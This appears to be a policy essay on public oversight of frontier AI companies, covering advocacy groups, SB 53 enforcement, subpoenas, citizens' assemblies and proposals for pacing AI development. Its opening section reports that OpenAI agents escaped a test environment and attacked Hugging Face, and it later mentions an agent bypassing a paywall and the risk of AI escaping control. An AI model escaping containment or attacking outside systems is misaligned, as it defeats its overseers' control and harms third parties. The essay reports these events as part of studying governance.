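In September the Midas Project had a simpler case against OpenAI. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to meet the new law, covers four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each danger, with different precautions at each tier. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without giving tiers for any of the four dangers. OpenAI did publish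 assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, but that framework has no category for loss of control, and in July the company's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach, but this does not explain the missing tiers. Anyone can confirm from the safety reports, without inside knowledge, that the tiers are missing. An outsider still can't tell whether OpenAI skipped the assessment or did it and kept the result private.

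Neither article reports a fine. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the attorney general decides whether to pursue them, and in February his office would not say whether it was investigating. He sued OpenAI in November 2026, but over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws on its first page, not SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it happened. A watchdog reading published documents could not have caught the attack sooner.

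### Going to court without an official

Advocacy groups can't enforce SB 53, so some have turned to other laws. On 12 November 2026, four days before California sued, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. The nonprofits were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the consumer organisation Public Citizen. They want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the companies did not immediately respond.

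The groups are suing under California's unfair competition law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to address the harms these models could cause. That may give them standing to sue, but it is a narrow basis for asking a judge to halt an industry.

Advocacy groups can also represent someone who has been harmed. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), for example, the group's lawyers represent one man, Allan Brooks, against OpenAI and Altman. An injured person has a more obvious right to sue than the group does, but the case covers only what happened to that person, and a settlement can end it before the company has to disclose much.

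### How community groups gained leverage over banks

American banking offers an older model in which groups did not have to find their own way into court. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, regulators judge how well each bank meets the credit needs of the places where it does business, including poor neighbourhoods. Scholars Strategy Network's *Regulation, Participation, and Policy Design* picks out four features that let community groups take part in enforcing it:

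- The standards were broad and flexible, so local groups could help specify what their own area needed.
- The agency collected data on bank lending and made them public.
- Groups could ask for a review of a bank that fell short, which prompted inspections where regulators had been lax.
- A bank needed a good score to win approval for a merger.

Suppose a bank wants to buy a smaller rival and expects the purchase to earn it an extra $2 million a month. A community group looks up public lending data and finds that the bank made 200 home loans last year in a prosperous district and ten in a poor one of the same size. It asks for a review rather than suing. If the review would delay the purchase by six months, the bank stands to lose $12 million, so it gains by promising to open a branch and lend more in the poor district, even if that costs it $3 million.

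This leverage is weaker over banks that aren't planning a merger, because they have much less to fear from a bad score. According to the Scholars Strategy Network account, the Act created real countervailing power only in cities where community groups were well organised.

SB 53 only partly reproduces these features. Its standards are flexible, but each company writes its own. Companies publish safety reports, but not in a common format that would let a small group compare developers. Anyone can write to the attorney general, but the attorney general doesn't have to reply. Most importantly, nothing a company wants depends on having a good record under SB 53, and a $1 million fine is small for a business of OpenAI's size.

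The restructuring was different because OpenAI needed two officials not to object, much as a bank needs approval for a merger. This is the most likely reason that campaign ended in 20 concessions, while the Midas Project's allegations, which were at least as specific, ended in a statement of confidence. A legislature could strengthen advocacy groups by making a good safety record a condition of something AI companies need repeatedly, such as government contracts.

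### Who answers when governments consult

Groups also try to influence the rules. Public consultations are the official way to do this, and in *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined the outcomes of three consultations on AI. Australia asked about responsible AI in general, Colombia about a national AI roadmap, and the United States about models whose weights developers release for anyone to use.

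| | Australia, 2023 | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | about two months | about five weeks | just over a week |
| Published responses | 447 | 326 | 73 |
| Individuals | 161 | 241 | 1 |
| Companies and trade associations | 136 | 39 | 18 |
| Universities and research bodies | 66 | 25 | 42 |
| Nonprofits | 65 | 17 | 3 |

(Australia received 510 responses but kept some confidential. Colombia classified people by the sector they worked in, so its figures are not strictly comparable.)

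Businesses outnumbered nonprofits by about two to one in Australia and the United States and by six to one in Colombia. None of the governments advertised widely. The American notice had nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia released its draft two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the announcement. At least one respondent had trouble finding it.

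The comments seem to have changed little. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the deadline, with the same structure and content as the draft, though the ministry told the researchers that it had incorporated relevant contributions. The American report did not show how comments had influenced it. Australia did best, publishing a summary of the comments and setting up a temporary expert group that many had asked for, which operated until September 2024. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three was truly responsive.

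That seems harsh on Australia. The researchers could also judge only by what governments documented, so they would have missed a comment that changed an official's mind without leaving a record. But they chose countries that publish the responses they receive, and more secretive governments may well do worse. For a group with few staff, responding to a consultation looks like a worse use of time than working directly on a bill, as Encode did on SB 53.

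### Money, and who supplies it

The Midas Project has one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston, and took in less than $75,000 in the year before its dispute with OpenAI began. A group that small can follow one or two companies closely, but it could close if a single donor withdrew. By comparison, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology investors and AI firms, raised more than $100 million in 2025.

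Advocacy groups with small budgets also face questions about who funds them. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the groups that opposed the company's restructuring kept avoiding these questions, and that their backers might own shares in competitors. The groups deny any ties to Musk or Meta, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said her organisation respects OpenAI and wants its mission to succeed.

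Even with a denial that Musk is paying, the public doesn't know who is, and American charities can generally keep their donors' names private. O'Leary's question is fair to ask of any group that wants a formal role in oversight. Groups could answer it by publishing their large donors' names, which would inform everyone, not just the company they criticise.

AI companies may also become important donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports unease among nonprofit leaders about the charity that now controls OpenAI and shares most of its directors with the company. A group that hopes for a grant from the foundation has a reason to go easy on ChatGPT, even if nobody asks it to.

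### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI served subpoenas (legal demands for documents) on at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) gives the fullest account. Johnston was served at home on 19 August. OpenAI demanded every source of the Midas Project's funding, with dates and amounts, and all the group's documents about OpenAI's governance and structure. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that it also asked for the group's communications with journalists. A sheriff's deputy served Calvin at dinner, and Encode's subpoena covered its communications about SB 53.

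Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the demands. He said that Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing the restructuring, and that the other groups also seemed to oppose it and could in theory have Musk's backing. Some of the evidence for links to Musk was weak. OpenAI suspected one group partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, but the owners explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

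Johnston said he wouldn't have minded being asked whether Musk funded him. He objected to the breadth of the demands, and others supported him on this. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, found it "really hard" to see their relevance to the case. In August, after seeing the scope of OpenAI's requests, a judge said the court was reconsidering how much evidence the company could seek. OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

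OpenAI's requests for evidence burdened its critics, although a company has a right to collect evidence for a trial and nobody has proved that OpenAI meant to frighten them. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston did not have to hand over everything, but every insurer he approached for legal coverage refused him, at least one of them because of the dispute. The files OpenAI wanted included the confidential interviews behind *The OpenAI Files*. Former employees will be less willing to talk to a watchdog if the company can later read what they said.

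The subpoenas did not silence the groups. The Midas Project made both of its SB 53 allegations afterwards. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which was also subpoenaed, now represents the nonprofits in the November 2026 lawsuit. Musk's SpaceX is a defendant in that case, which suggests the group is not a front for him.

### Exaggeration and disagreement

Groups that depend on attention have a reason to make things sound as bad as possible, and the November lawsuit and its announcement contain examples. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists a false tip to the Philadelphia police and an agent that got past a paywall to see vote counts in Georgia as AI "attacks". Its introduction quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" but omits the 75% chance he gives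 of it going well, which Swenson includes. The headline of Public Citizen's announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), describes AI systems "that Proliferate Bioweapons", though the complaint's opening presents this as a danger, not something that has happened.

The groups can answer that the most alarming words in the complaint come from the companies' own chief executives, and that independent experts share their fears. They have a point, and a lawsuit is meant to be one-sided because the defendants can reply. But a regulator who relied on such a document would have to check every item in it. The *OpenAI Report Card* needs similar care because it treats an appointment made six weeks before the deadline as a public-relations move, though OpenAI could fairly say that it had kept its promise.

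Campaigners also disagree about which harms matter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, organised an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored people AI was already harming. The argument is about where limited attention and money should go, so more evidence may not settle it.

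Recent incidents have brought some of these critics together. Public Citizen campaigns for consumers and the Heat Initiative for children's safety online, yet both joined the Alliance for Secure AI in a case about losing control of the technology. They still disagree with other critics about the remedy. Encode wants OpenAI's mission to succeed, whereas the November plaintiffs write that the companies "must be stopped". No one could negotiate a deal with officials on behalf of all the advocacy groups. The disagreement benefits the public in one way, because groups with different fears watch different things.

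### What a lasting group can do that a temporary panel cannot

Advocacy groups can keep monitoring a company after a citizens' panel has finished its work. Not For Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general in April 2025, assessed OpenAI's new plan in May, and judged the final agreement in November. Other campaigners were checking the terms a year later. A citizens' panel that met in April 2025 could have given a considered opinion on the first plan, but OpenAI dropped that plan within three weeks. The deadline for the extra director OpenAI promised was eighteen months away, and someone had to remember to check whether the company had met it.

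Groups can also choose their own questions. Twice in 2026, the Midas Project asked whether OpenAI was following its safety framework, a question neither OpenAI nor Meta had put to the people they consulted. Both times it asked soon after a release, while the model was still in the news and reporters were willing to ask OpenAI about the allegation.

The last difference is that advocacy groups can more easily hear from people inside the companies. An employee worried about a safety test may take months to decide to talk, and will want to know who will protect her identity. A group that she knows how to reach, and that has a record of keeping confidences, can wait for her and go back to her when the company disputes her account. A panel would hear from her only if she came forward during the few weekends when it was sitting.

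## Who controls a panel's agenda, and are its recommendations carried out?

Someone has to write the question for a citizens' panel, prepare the briefing, choose the witnesses, hire the facilitators, turn the discussion into recommendations and decide which of them to accept. A sponsor who controls most of these steps may get a convenient answer even if the members were chosen by a fair lottery and nobody was bribed.

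The organisers of a recent assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, faced most of these choices. The county, part of the Seattle area, has more than 870,000 people, and its assembly was apparently the first on AI in the United States. The assembly considered how the county should use AI, so it had no power over AI companies, but the organisers of a panel with that power would have to make the same decisions. The county council voted 3–1 for the idea in July 2025, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026). Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, then ran the assembly with money from five foundations.

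Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters and chose 40 residents from those who replied. *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article from the consultancy Barrett and Greene, reports that 32 came on the first day and 29 helped write the final recommendations, though some later accounts say 40 people deliberated. The panel met for three weekends in May and June 2026, and each member received $500 for about 40 hours of work.

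### The question

The organisers announced that the assembly would consider "how the county should use AI to make services more effective and efficient" (National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*). That wording assumes the county will use AI. One member, Hillary Moralez, arrived hoping to stop its use altogether and came to see this as "completely not an option". Members could still recommend strict limits, and the only proposal they passed unanimously would allow the county to use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem.

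Another member, Jessica Rhodes, wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres. She told reporters that whenever somebody raised them, the facilitators steered the group back to its subject. She and a few others wrote environmental proposals in their spare time. After some argument, the facilitators added these to the final report as an appendix (KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026)).

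Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, defended limiting the assembly to the council's question and to matters the county controls. Forty hours is a short time, and a county can do little with advice on national energy policy. But the county controls where companies may build. In late June the council paused data-centre development for at least six months, as Richmond reported in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium* (2026). The council could therefore have used the assembly's advice on data centres, although there is no sign that the appendix prompted the pause.

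The usual safeguard is to let members widen the agenda. The Irish government gave the Convention on the Constitution (2012–2014) eight topics and allowed it to add others. Its members chose parliamentary reform and economic and social rights. They voted by a large majority to strengthen those rights in the constitution, but the government controlled what happened next, and no government has put the change to a referendum.

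Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, goes further. A permanent council of 24 citizens, drawn by lottery, chooses the subjects for the region's temporary assemblies. Politicians can suggest a subject but do not have the final say. This is the stronger protection because the people who pick the question have no stake in avoiding it. An AI company that wanted to show good faith could let such a council decide whether its next panel should discuss how polite its chatbot should be or how dangerous a model must be before the company has to withhold it.

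### The briefing and the witnesses

The usual safeguard is to have people with opposing views check the briefing or, as in South Korea, write parts of it. Newig's review of expert influence supports this safeguard if members also have enough time.

In Snohomish County, the speakers included computer scientists, a law professor, a city councillor who also works for Dell, and Erna Solberg, the former prime minister of Norway, who happened to be in town. Al Hleileh, the chief executive of Civic Marketplace, a company involved in government purchasing, also spoke. In an article that his own company supported, he said he was impressed that members asked what happens to their data when someone buys a supplier, and who is accountable when an algorithm influences a decision about a permit.

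Members received a list of the AI tools the county already used, including number-plate cameras and a system that suggests questions to 911 operators, and some were startled by its length. No county employees spoke to the assembly, and several members asked why they could not hear from the staff who would have to follow their rules. The county executive's office said it had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, although Nate Nehring, a Republican councilmember who sponsored the project, had recommended sending some from the IT department.

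Keeping the sponsor out of the room prevents it from charming or pressuring panel members, but it also prevents members from questioning the people who know most. This would be a bigger problem at an AI company, where only employees may know why a safety test ended early. A better arrangement would require the company to send any employees the panel asks for, and then let an independent specialist respond to what they say.

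### The facilitators and the drafting

A facilitator influences a discussion by choosing which remarks to write down and when to move on. Sponsors therefore usually hire an outside organisation to run the discussion, and many also ask an independent evaluator to watch. Snohomish County had both, but the evaluator, FIDE North America, also advised on the assembly's design. This weakened the safeguard because FIDE had to assess the results of its own advice. Neither arrangement prevented Rhodes's complaint, but the facilitators agreed to publish an appendix, which let outsiders see what the main report had left out.

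The best protection during drafting is for members to write the text themselves. Youngblood said that they started "with a blank page", and on the last weekend they edited proposals on screens at their tables. In the French climate convention, which had a more complicated task, lawyers helped members turn their ideas into legal language. But experts can change a proposal's meaning while tidying its wording. In Paris's permanent citizens' assembly, members draft with officials. Claudia Chwalisz describes the lessons of that assembly in a chapter of *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*.

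Voting rules also affect the result. In Snohomish County, a proposal needed 80% support to become a formal recommendation. A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace a whole department or type of job, received 79%. If all 29 members voted, it was one vote short. The final report still listed it under "broad support", a category for proposals with between 50% and 80%, so the council could see how close the vote was.

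A high threshold makes it hard for a sponsor to dismiss a recommendation as the work of a narrow majority. But it also lets any six of 29 members block a proposal, and it encourages vague recommendations. Members disagreed over whether the county should stop using a system once its error rate passed 15% or a figure nearer 5%. But more than 95% agreed that the county should "consider" how AI would affect its budget, a recommendation that a council can accept without changing anything.

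Members voted anonymously, which protected them from pressure, but they could see the running count as they voted. A late voter would have known when a proposal was one vote short. Hiding the count until everyone had voted would have had no drawback.

### What the sponsor accepts

Even a panel that controlled every earlier step would usually have to submit its report to someone who could ignore it. The usual safeguard is for the recipient to promise, before the panel first meets, to answer each recommendation and explain any refusal. Councillors in Lexington, Kentucky, made this kind of commitment to an assembly that reviewed the city's charter, according to lexingtonky.news' *Inside Lexington’s unusual experiment in citizen-led governance*.

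Accounts differ on what the Snohomish council promised. The organisers' page, the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, says only that the council would "formally receive" the recommendations. *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for more public participation, says the council also agreed to respond to them. HeraldNet expected the council to state which proposals it would carry out, and why.

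The assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. Among other changes, staff would have to disclose when they used AI to answer residents' emails, a human would always make the final decision, and residents would have legal recourse if the county leaked their data. Jared Mead, a Democratic councilmember who co-sponsored the project, doubted that the council could adopt every proposal but said he would be disappointed if it just filed them away (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*).

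Members presented their report on 8 July, and the council recognised their work, as Richmond reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that the council had voted on any of the 35 proposals. *Assembling in the Age of AI*, New America's notice for a November discussion at which Mead and Nehring were due to speak, gives the number of proposals members approved but names none that the county had adopted.

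The council must hold public hearings before it makes law, so five months is too soon to call the assembly a failure. But the promise apparently included no date for a full response, so residents can't easily tell a slow answer from a refusal. A company that set no deadline could likewise avoid answering a panel by saying indefinitely that its teams were "reviewing" the advice.

### How much power has the sponsor given away?

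*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a six-level scale for how much of a decision an organisation has handed to a democratic process. It is modelled on the scale engineers use for self-driving cars, which ranks a car by how much of the driving its software does. The paper illustrates the levels using the example of rules on how far an AI model may try to persuade people.

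| Level | Who decides the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company writes them alone. |
| 1 | A public process gives advice, which the company interprets as it likes. |
| 2 | The process writes rules that take effect unless the company changes or vetoes them by a procedure it fixed beforehand. |
| 3 | The rules are binding, provided they are legal and technically possible. |
| 4 | A set event, such as the launch of a new model, automatically starts a binding process. |
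| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes happen. |

An organisation can give a panel different levels of power over different decisions. For example, it might let the panel veto its rules on political persuasion but only advise on which models to release.

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's collective constitution at about level 1, because the company's researchers decided how to filter and reword the public's statements. The exercise could have reached level 2 if the company had set rules in advance for merging, accepting and rejecting statements, and level 3 if it had committed to using the result.

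By the same test, Snohomish County's assembly was also at level 1. The council had not promised to adopt anything by default, and it alone could decide what each recommendation would mean in law. For the assembly to reach level 2, the council would have had to agree, for example, to put each proposal into a draft ordinance unless a majority of councilmembers voted to remove it on grounds they had already published.

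The two exercises have the same rating, although only the assembly's members met, questioned experts and wrote joint proposals. Ovadya and colleagues assess such differences separately, asking how good the process is, whether the sponsor is able and willing to carry out the result, and whether outsiders trust it. They also ask whether powerful watchdogs hold the sponsor to its promise. They warn against moving up the scale too quickly, because a company could bind itself to a bad decision made by poorly informed people.

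The scale's main weakness is that a sponsor can reach a higher level by asking a less important question. Meta would reach level 3 if it let a panel make a binding choice between two designs for a privacy notice, but only level 1 if it asked a panel for advice on the far more important question of whether to release a dangerous model. The scale is useful only alongside a description of the question the sponsor gave the panel.

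### DemocracyNext's criticism of the companies

DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* summarises a speech in Brussels in which its founder, Chwalisz, criticised the companies' exercises. She said that the labs set the agenda and often leave out the most important questions, and that public input is only advisory. She also said the exercises fall short of established standards because they take place online, draw on narrow samples, sometimes exclude people who know little about AI, and have unclear effects. She asked whether a process commissioned by the organisation it is meant to govern can ever be real oversight, or is a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy.

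The record of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta supports all three criticisms. DemocracyNext promotes citizens' assemblies, so it has some interest in finding the alternatives inadequate, but Chwalisz calls the experiments building blocks for something better.

Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, give the companies' best reply. A company can try a new method in weeks, while a legislature may need years. It also knows its own products and serves people in many countries that no single government represents. Advisory experiments allow it to learn which methods work before the results are binding, and governments can later adopt the successful ones. If a company had bound itself to the results of its first online poll, it might have been stuck with a rule that participants would have rejected after spending an afternoon with an expert.

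This is a good defence of starting with advice. It becomes less convincing with each new exercise, because a company that learns from its experiments should eventually give the better ones more power. It also answers only the second and third criticisms. A company does not need years of practice before letting someone else choose the question, and it can explain each refusal without giving up any control.

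Meta has shown that a company can bind itself to outsiders' decisions. Its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts and public figures, makes binding decisions about whether individual posts stay on Facebook and Instagram. Ovadya and colleagues put this authority at level 4. The board's advice on Meta's general policies is not binding and counts as level 1. The board's members were not chosen to represent the public, but a company could give a randomly selected panel the same kind of authority over a defined set of decisions.

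### France's 149 proposals

A strong promise does not guarantee that recommendations will be carried out either. In 2019, after months of protests that began over a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron agreed to convene 150 citizens to find fair ways to cut France's greenhouse-gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. He promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. That would have been at least level 2 on Ovadya's scale.

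The convention produced 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron accepted 146 and rejected three: a lower speed limit on motorways, a tax on dividends, and a change to the constitution's preamble. Ministers later said that the government had carried out or begun about a hundred. Reporterre, an environmental news site, found in 2021 that the government had adopted only about 10% unchanged. When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

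These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever the train took less than four hours. Parliament set the limit at two and a half hours, and in practice the ban ended only a few routes. A minister can count that proposal as carried out, a journalist can count it as weakened, and a member who cares about emissions can say most of the benefit was lost.

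Honest counts of how many recommendations were carried out can differ widely, depending on what qualifies. Suppose a panel makes ten proposals. Parliament enacts two as written and three in a weaker form, four are in a bill or a spending plan, and the government refuses one. The rate is 20% if only exact adoption counts, 50% if any enacted version counts, and 90% if proposals in a bill or a spending plan count too. The rate also depends on the date of the count, since the bill may fail.

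The percentage of proposals adopted also gives each proposal equal weight, whatever its size. The convention wanted owners to renovate badly insulated homes by 2040, which would have affected millions of buildings. The government preferred subsidies and a gradual ban on renting out the worst-insulated homes. Adopting ten small measures in full would raise the percentage more than adopting the renovation proposal, but would do much less for the climate.

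An AI company could use any of these methods to make its record look better, so the panel and the company should agree on one before the panel votes. For each recommendation, they could write down its exact wording, what would count as completion, who is responsible and when it is due. If a panel asked for outside testing of every new model and the company arranged it only for its largest one, they would record a partial result and the reason for it.

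### What a referendum changes

Ireland has put several panel recommendations to referendums. The Convention on the Constitution, made up of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair, voted 79% in favor of same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended allowing abortion, and 66% of voters chose in 2018 to remove the constitutional ban.

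A referendum makes it harder for a government to weaken a recommendation quietly, because the government has to publish one text and accept a yes or no vote. It also answers much of Lafont's objection to panels, since the people who must live with the rule decide on it. The clear result also ends disputes over whether a recommendation counts as carried out, as with same-sex marriage in Ireland.

But the government still chooses which recommendations go to voters and how to word them. The convention also recommended lowering the voting age to 16, but no referendum followed. A later assembly recommended that the constitution oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care. In 2024 the government offered a weaker text, under which the state would only "strive" to support family care, and 74% of voters rejected it. Some opponents wanted a stronger text while others wanted no change,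 so the result doesn't show what voters thought of the assembly's version.

Voters may also disagree with a panel. On the day in 2015 that Irish voters approved same-sex marriage, 73% rejected the convention's proposal to let people under 35 stand for president.

When a panel's recommendation goes to a referendum, the rules of the vote can decide the outcome. In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 citizens recommended a new electoral system in 2004. Almost 58% of voters supported it the next year, but the provincial government had set the threshold at 60%, so the province kept its existing system.

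A referendum on AI would suit a question of lasting principle, such as whether the law should forbid the release of models above a certain level of danger. It could not settle whether a particular model had reached that level. Because a company has no electorate of its own, a legislature would have to call the vote or give citizens the right to demand one.

### After the panel goes home

A panel normally loses its staff, budget and right to ask questions after its last meeting. If the sponsor later misses a deadline, no member has the authority to demand an explanation.

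The assembly's members had foreseen the problem. One of their main recommendations was a "human oversight board" of technical experts, residents and county employees, which would classify each AI system by risk and plan how to audit it. Mhindra Lukka, a member of the assembly, said the board could deal with issues the assembly had no time to consider. But the board will exist only if the council creates it, and the county employees on it would be checking their own employer.

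Members of the French convention founded an association, Les 150, which tracked what the government did with their proposals and argued in public for the original versions. The organisers also reconvened the members to assess the government's response, which they rated 3.3 out of 10. Cyril Dion, a film-maker and campaigner who had helped to guarantee the convention's independence, started a petition to defend its work, and hundreds of thousands of people signed. Parliament still passed a weaker law in 2021. The follow-up showed the public how the law differed from the proposals, but it gave nobody the power to correct it.

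In British Columbia, former assembly members spoke at public meetings and campaigned for their proposal before the 2005 vote. Some did so again before a second referendum in 2009, when support fell to 39%. They could explain how the assembly had reached its conclusion better than anyone else, but they were volunteers, and by 2009 several years had passed since they heard the evidence.

Advocacy groups have done the same work with more staff and experience. In Ireland, the coalition Together for Yes, which included long-established women's and abortion-rights organisations, led the campaign for the change the assembly had recommended. The groups had wanted this change for years before the assembly met, so they needed no prompting. But a group will pursue the recommendations that match its own aims, and a panel's other proposals may have no one to defend them.

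In Ostbelgien, a permanent citizens' council sets the agenda and monitors what becomes of recommendations. Most of its members have already served on an assembly, and they serve staggered eighteen-month terms. The regional parliament can reject recommendations, but it must discuss them with the citizens who wrote them and explain any refusal.

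## What roles are proposed for panels, and can they work with advocacy groups?

Ostbelgien's council advises a regional parliament. Theorists and campaigners have also proposed giving randomly chosen citizens a lasting role in overseeing AI companies. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) was an early call for this. Later proposals differ mainly in what the members would decide and what would make a company obey them.

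### A witness to a shared slowdown

In September 2026, Landemore and Tang proposed a citizens' assembly to set the pace of frontier AI. Its members would reflect the diversity of humanity, and it would be independent of AI companies and national governments.

Several heads of AI companies had just said AI progress should slow down, and by late July more than 1,200 employees had signed a petition for an international way to pace it. But no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think their position is closer to a stag hunt, which is easier to escape.

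The stag hunt comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep their places. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, so he leaves only if he expects somebody else to leave. For AI, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

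The two games differ in how dangerous the players think a race is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind. They object that a race would endanger the winner too, for instance by making it more likely that an AI escapes control or that a frightened rival starts a war. The middle column below gives their scores for one of two rivals (only the order of the scores matters). The last column subtracts an invented penalty for the danger, two points from each side if one races and three if both do.

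| Outcome | Danger ignored | Danger counted |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Only you race | 4 | 2 |
| Only your rival races | 0 | −2 |
| Both race | 2 | −1 |

In the middle column, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the last column, you do better to hold back if your rival will (3 against 2), but to race if your rival will (−1 against −2). Let *q* be the chance you give to your rival's holding back. Holding back is the better choice when

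3*q* − 2(1 − *q*) > 2*q* − (1 − *q*)

which simplifies to *q* > 1/2. If the danger cost three points and four instead of two and three, a confidence of just over one third would be enough. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes the same point in general terms: because a race would be so dangerous, states could cooperate even if their means of checking on each other were far from perfect.

Small changes in confidence matter more when there are several players. Suppose five companies must all hold back, and one of them thinks each of the other four is independently 80% likely to do so. The chance that all four will is 41%, so it races. If its confidence in each rival rose to 90%, the chance would rise to 66%, and it would hold back. A credible report could therefore end the race without anyone being punished.

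Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need verification and a witness they all believe. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged to admit could provide the verification. But the companies bring them in and set the danger levels, so rival companies have little reason to be reassured by the evaluators' reports, and rival governments have even less. An assembly that belonged to none of the players might be more credible.

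The argument depends on how leaders score the outcomes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a rivalry in which each state's security is

U = *m*₁ − ψ*m*₂

where *m*₁ is its own AI capability, *m*₂ is its rival's, and ψ measures how much the rival's strength worries it. The formula leaves out the danger of an accident, because the model assumes that leaders fear defeat now more than disaster later. A state that pauses then only loses ground, and no witness can change that. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) likewise finds that universal acceleration is the only stable outcome under certain conditions, although it accepts that the results of such models depend on their parameters.

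The stag hunt therefore describes people who already fear a disaster more than they want a lead. Amodei and Altman say they do, but the American government apparently doesn't. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that President Trump threatened to use criminal and regulatory powers against any AI company that slowed its work. The companies also say that antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, is the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. A witness could assure each company that the others were keeping to the pace, but could not protect any of them from government punishment for doing so.

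Government inspectors might also make better witnesses than a citizens' panel. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies, with read-only access to staff messages and work logs. Each government would probably trust its own inspectors more than randomly selected citizens. But inspectors could report only whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace. Somebody would still have to decide what that pace should be, and an assembly has a better claim to that role than to the role of witness.

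### A worldwide consultation

Landemore's plan of August 2026 has a broader subject: a statement of what people want from AI and what it should never do, which she calls a global constitution. She would prefer to start with in-person meetings in as many countries as possible, but thinks there may not be time. Her plan has three tiers:

1. AI models question hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft within months.
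2. Participants discuss the issues with one another online, helped by AI facilitators, and improve the draft.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, send their conclusions to a global assembly, which can ratify, amend or replace the text.

Companies would run the first tier because nobody else can reach so many people at once, and the United Nations would convene the global assembly. No court could enforce the result, which Landemore compares to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments and campaigners cite the Declaration against those who break it, though she admits that many signatories violate it every day. If companies or countries refused to take part, she thinks states could also exclude them from, for instance, joint safety research or favourable deals on computer chips.

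The plan has a serious weakness because it depends on company platforms, so the companies would collect and summarise the public's demands of them. Suppose millions of people ask for strict limits on romantic chatbots, and a model summarises this as a wish for "responsible companionship". Nobody outside the company could tell how much the summary had lost. The distortion could also be unintentional. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models often gave answers that reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and they reduced the world's moral differences. She suggests having several models debate the draft so that their disagreements are recorded, but a few companies would own all the models. Publishing the public's answers, with names removed, would be a better safeguard,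 since a university or an advocacy group could then write a rival summary.

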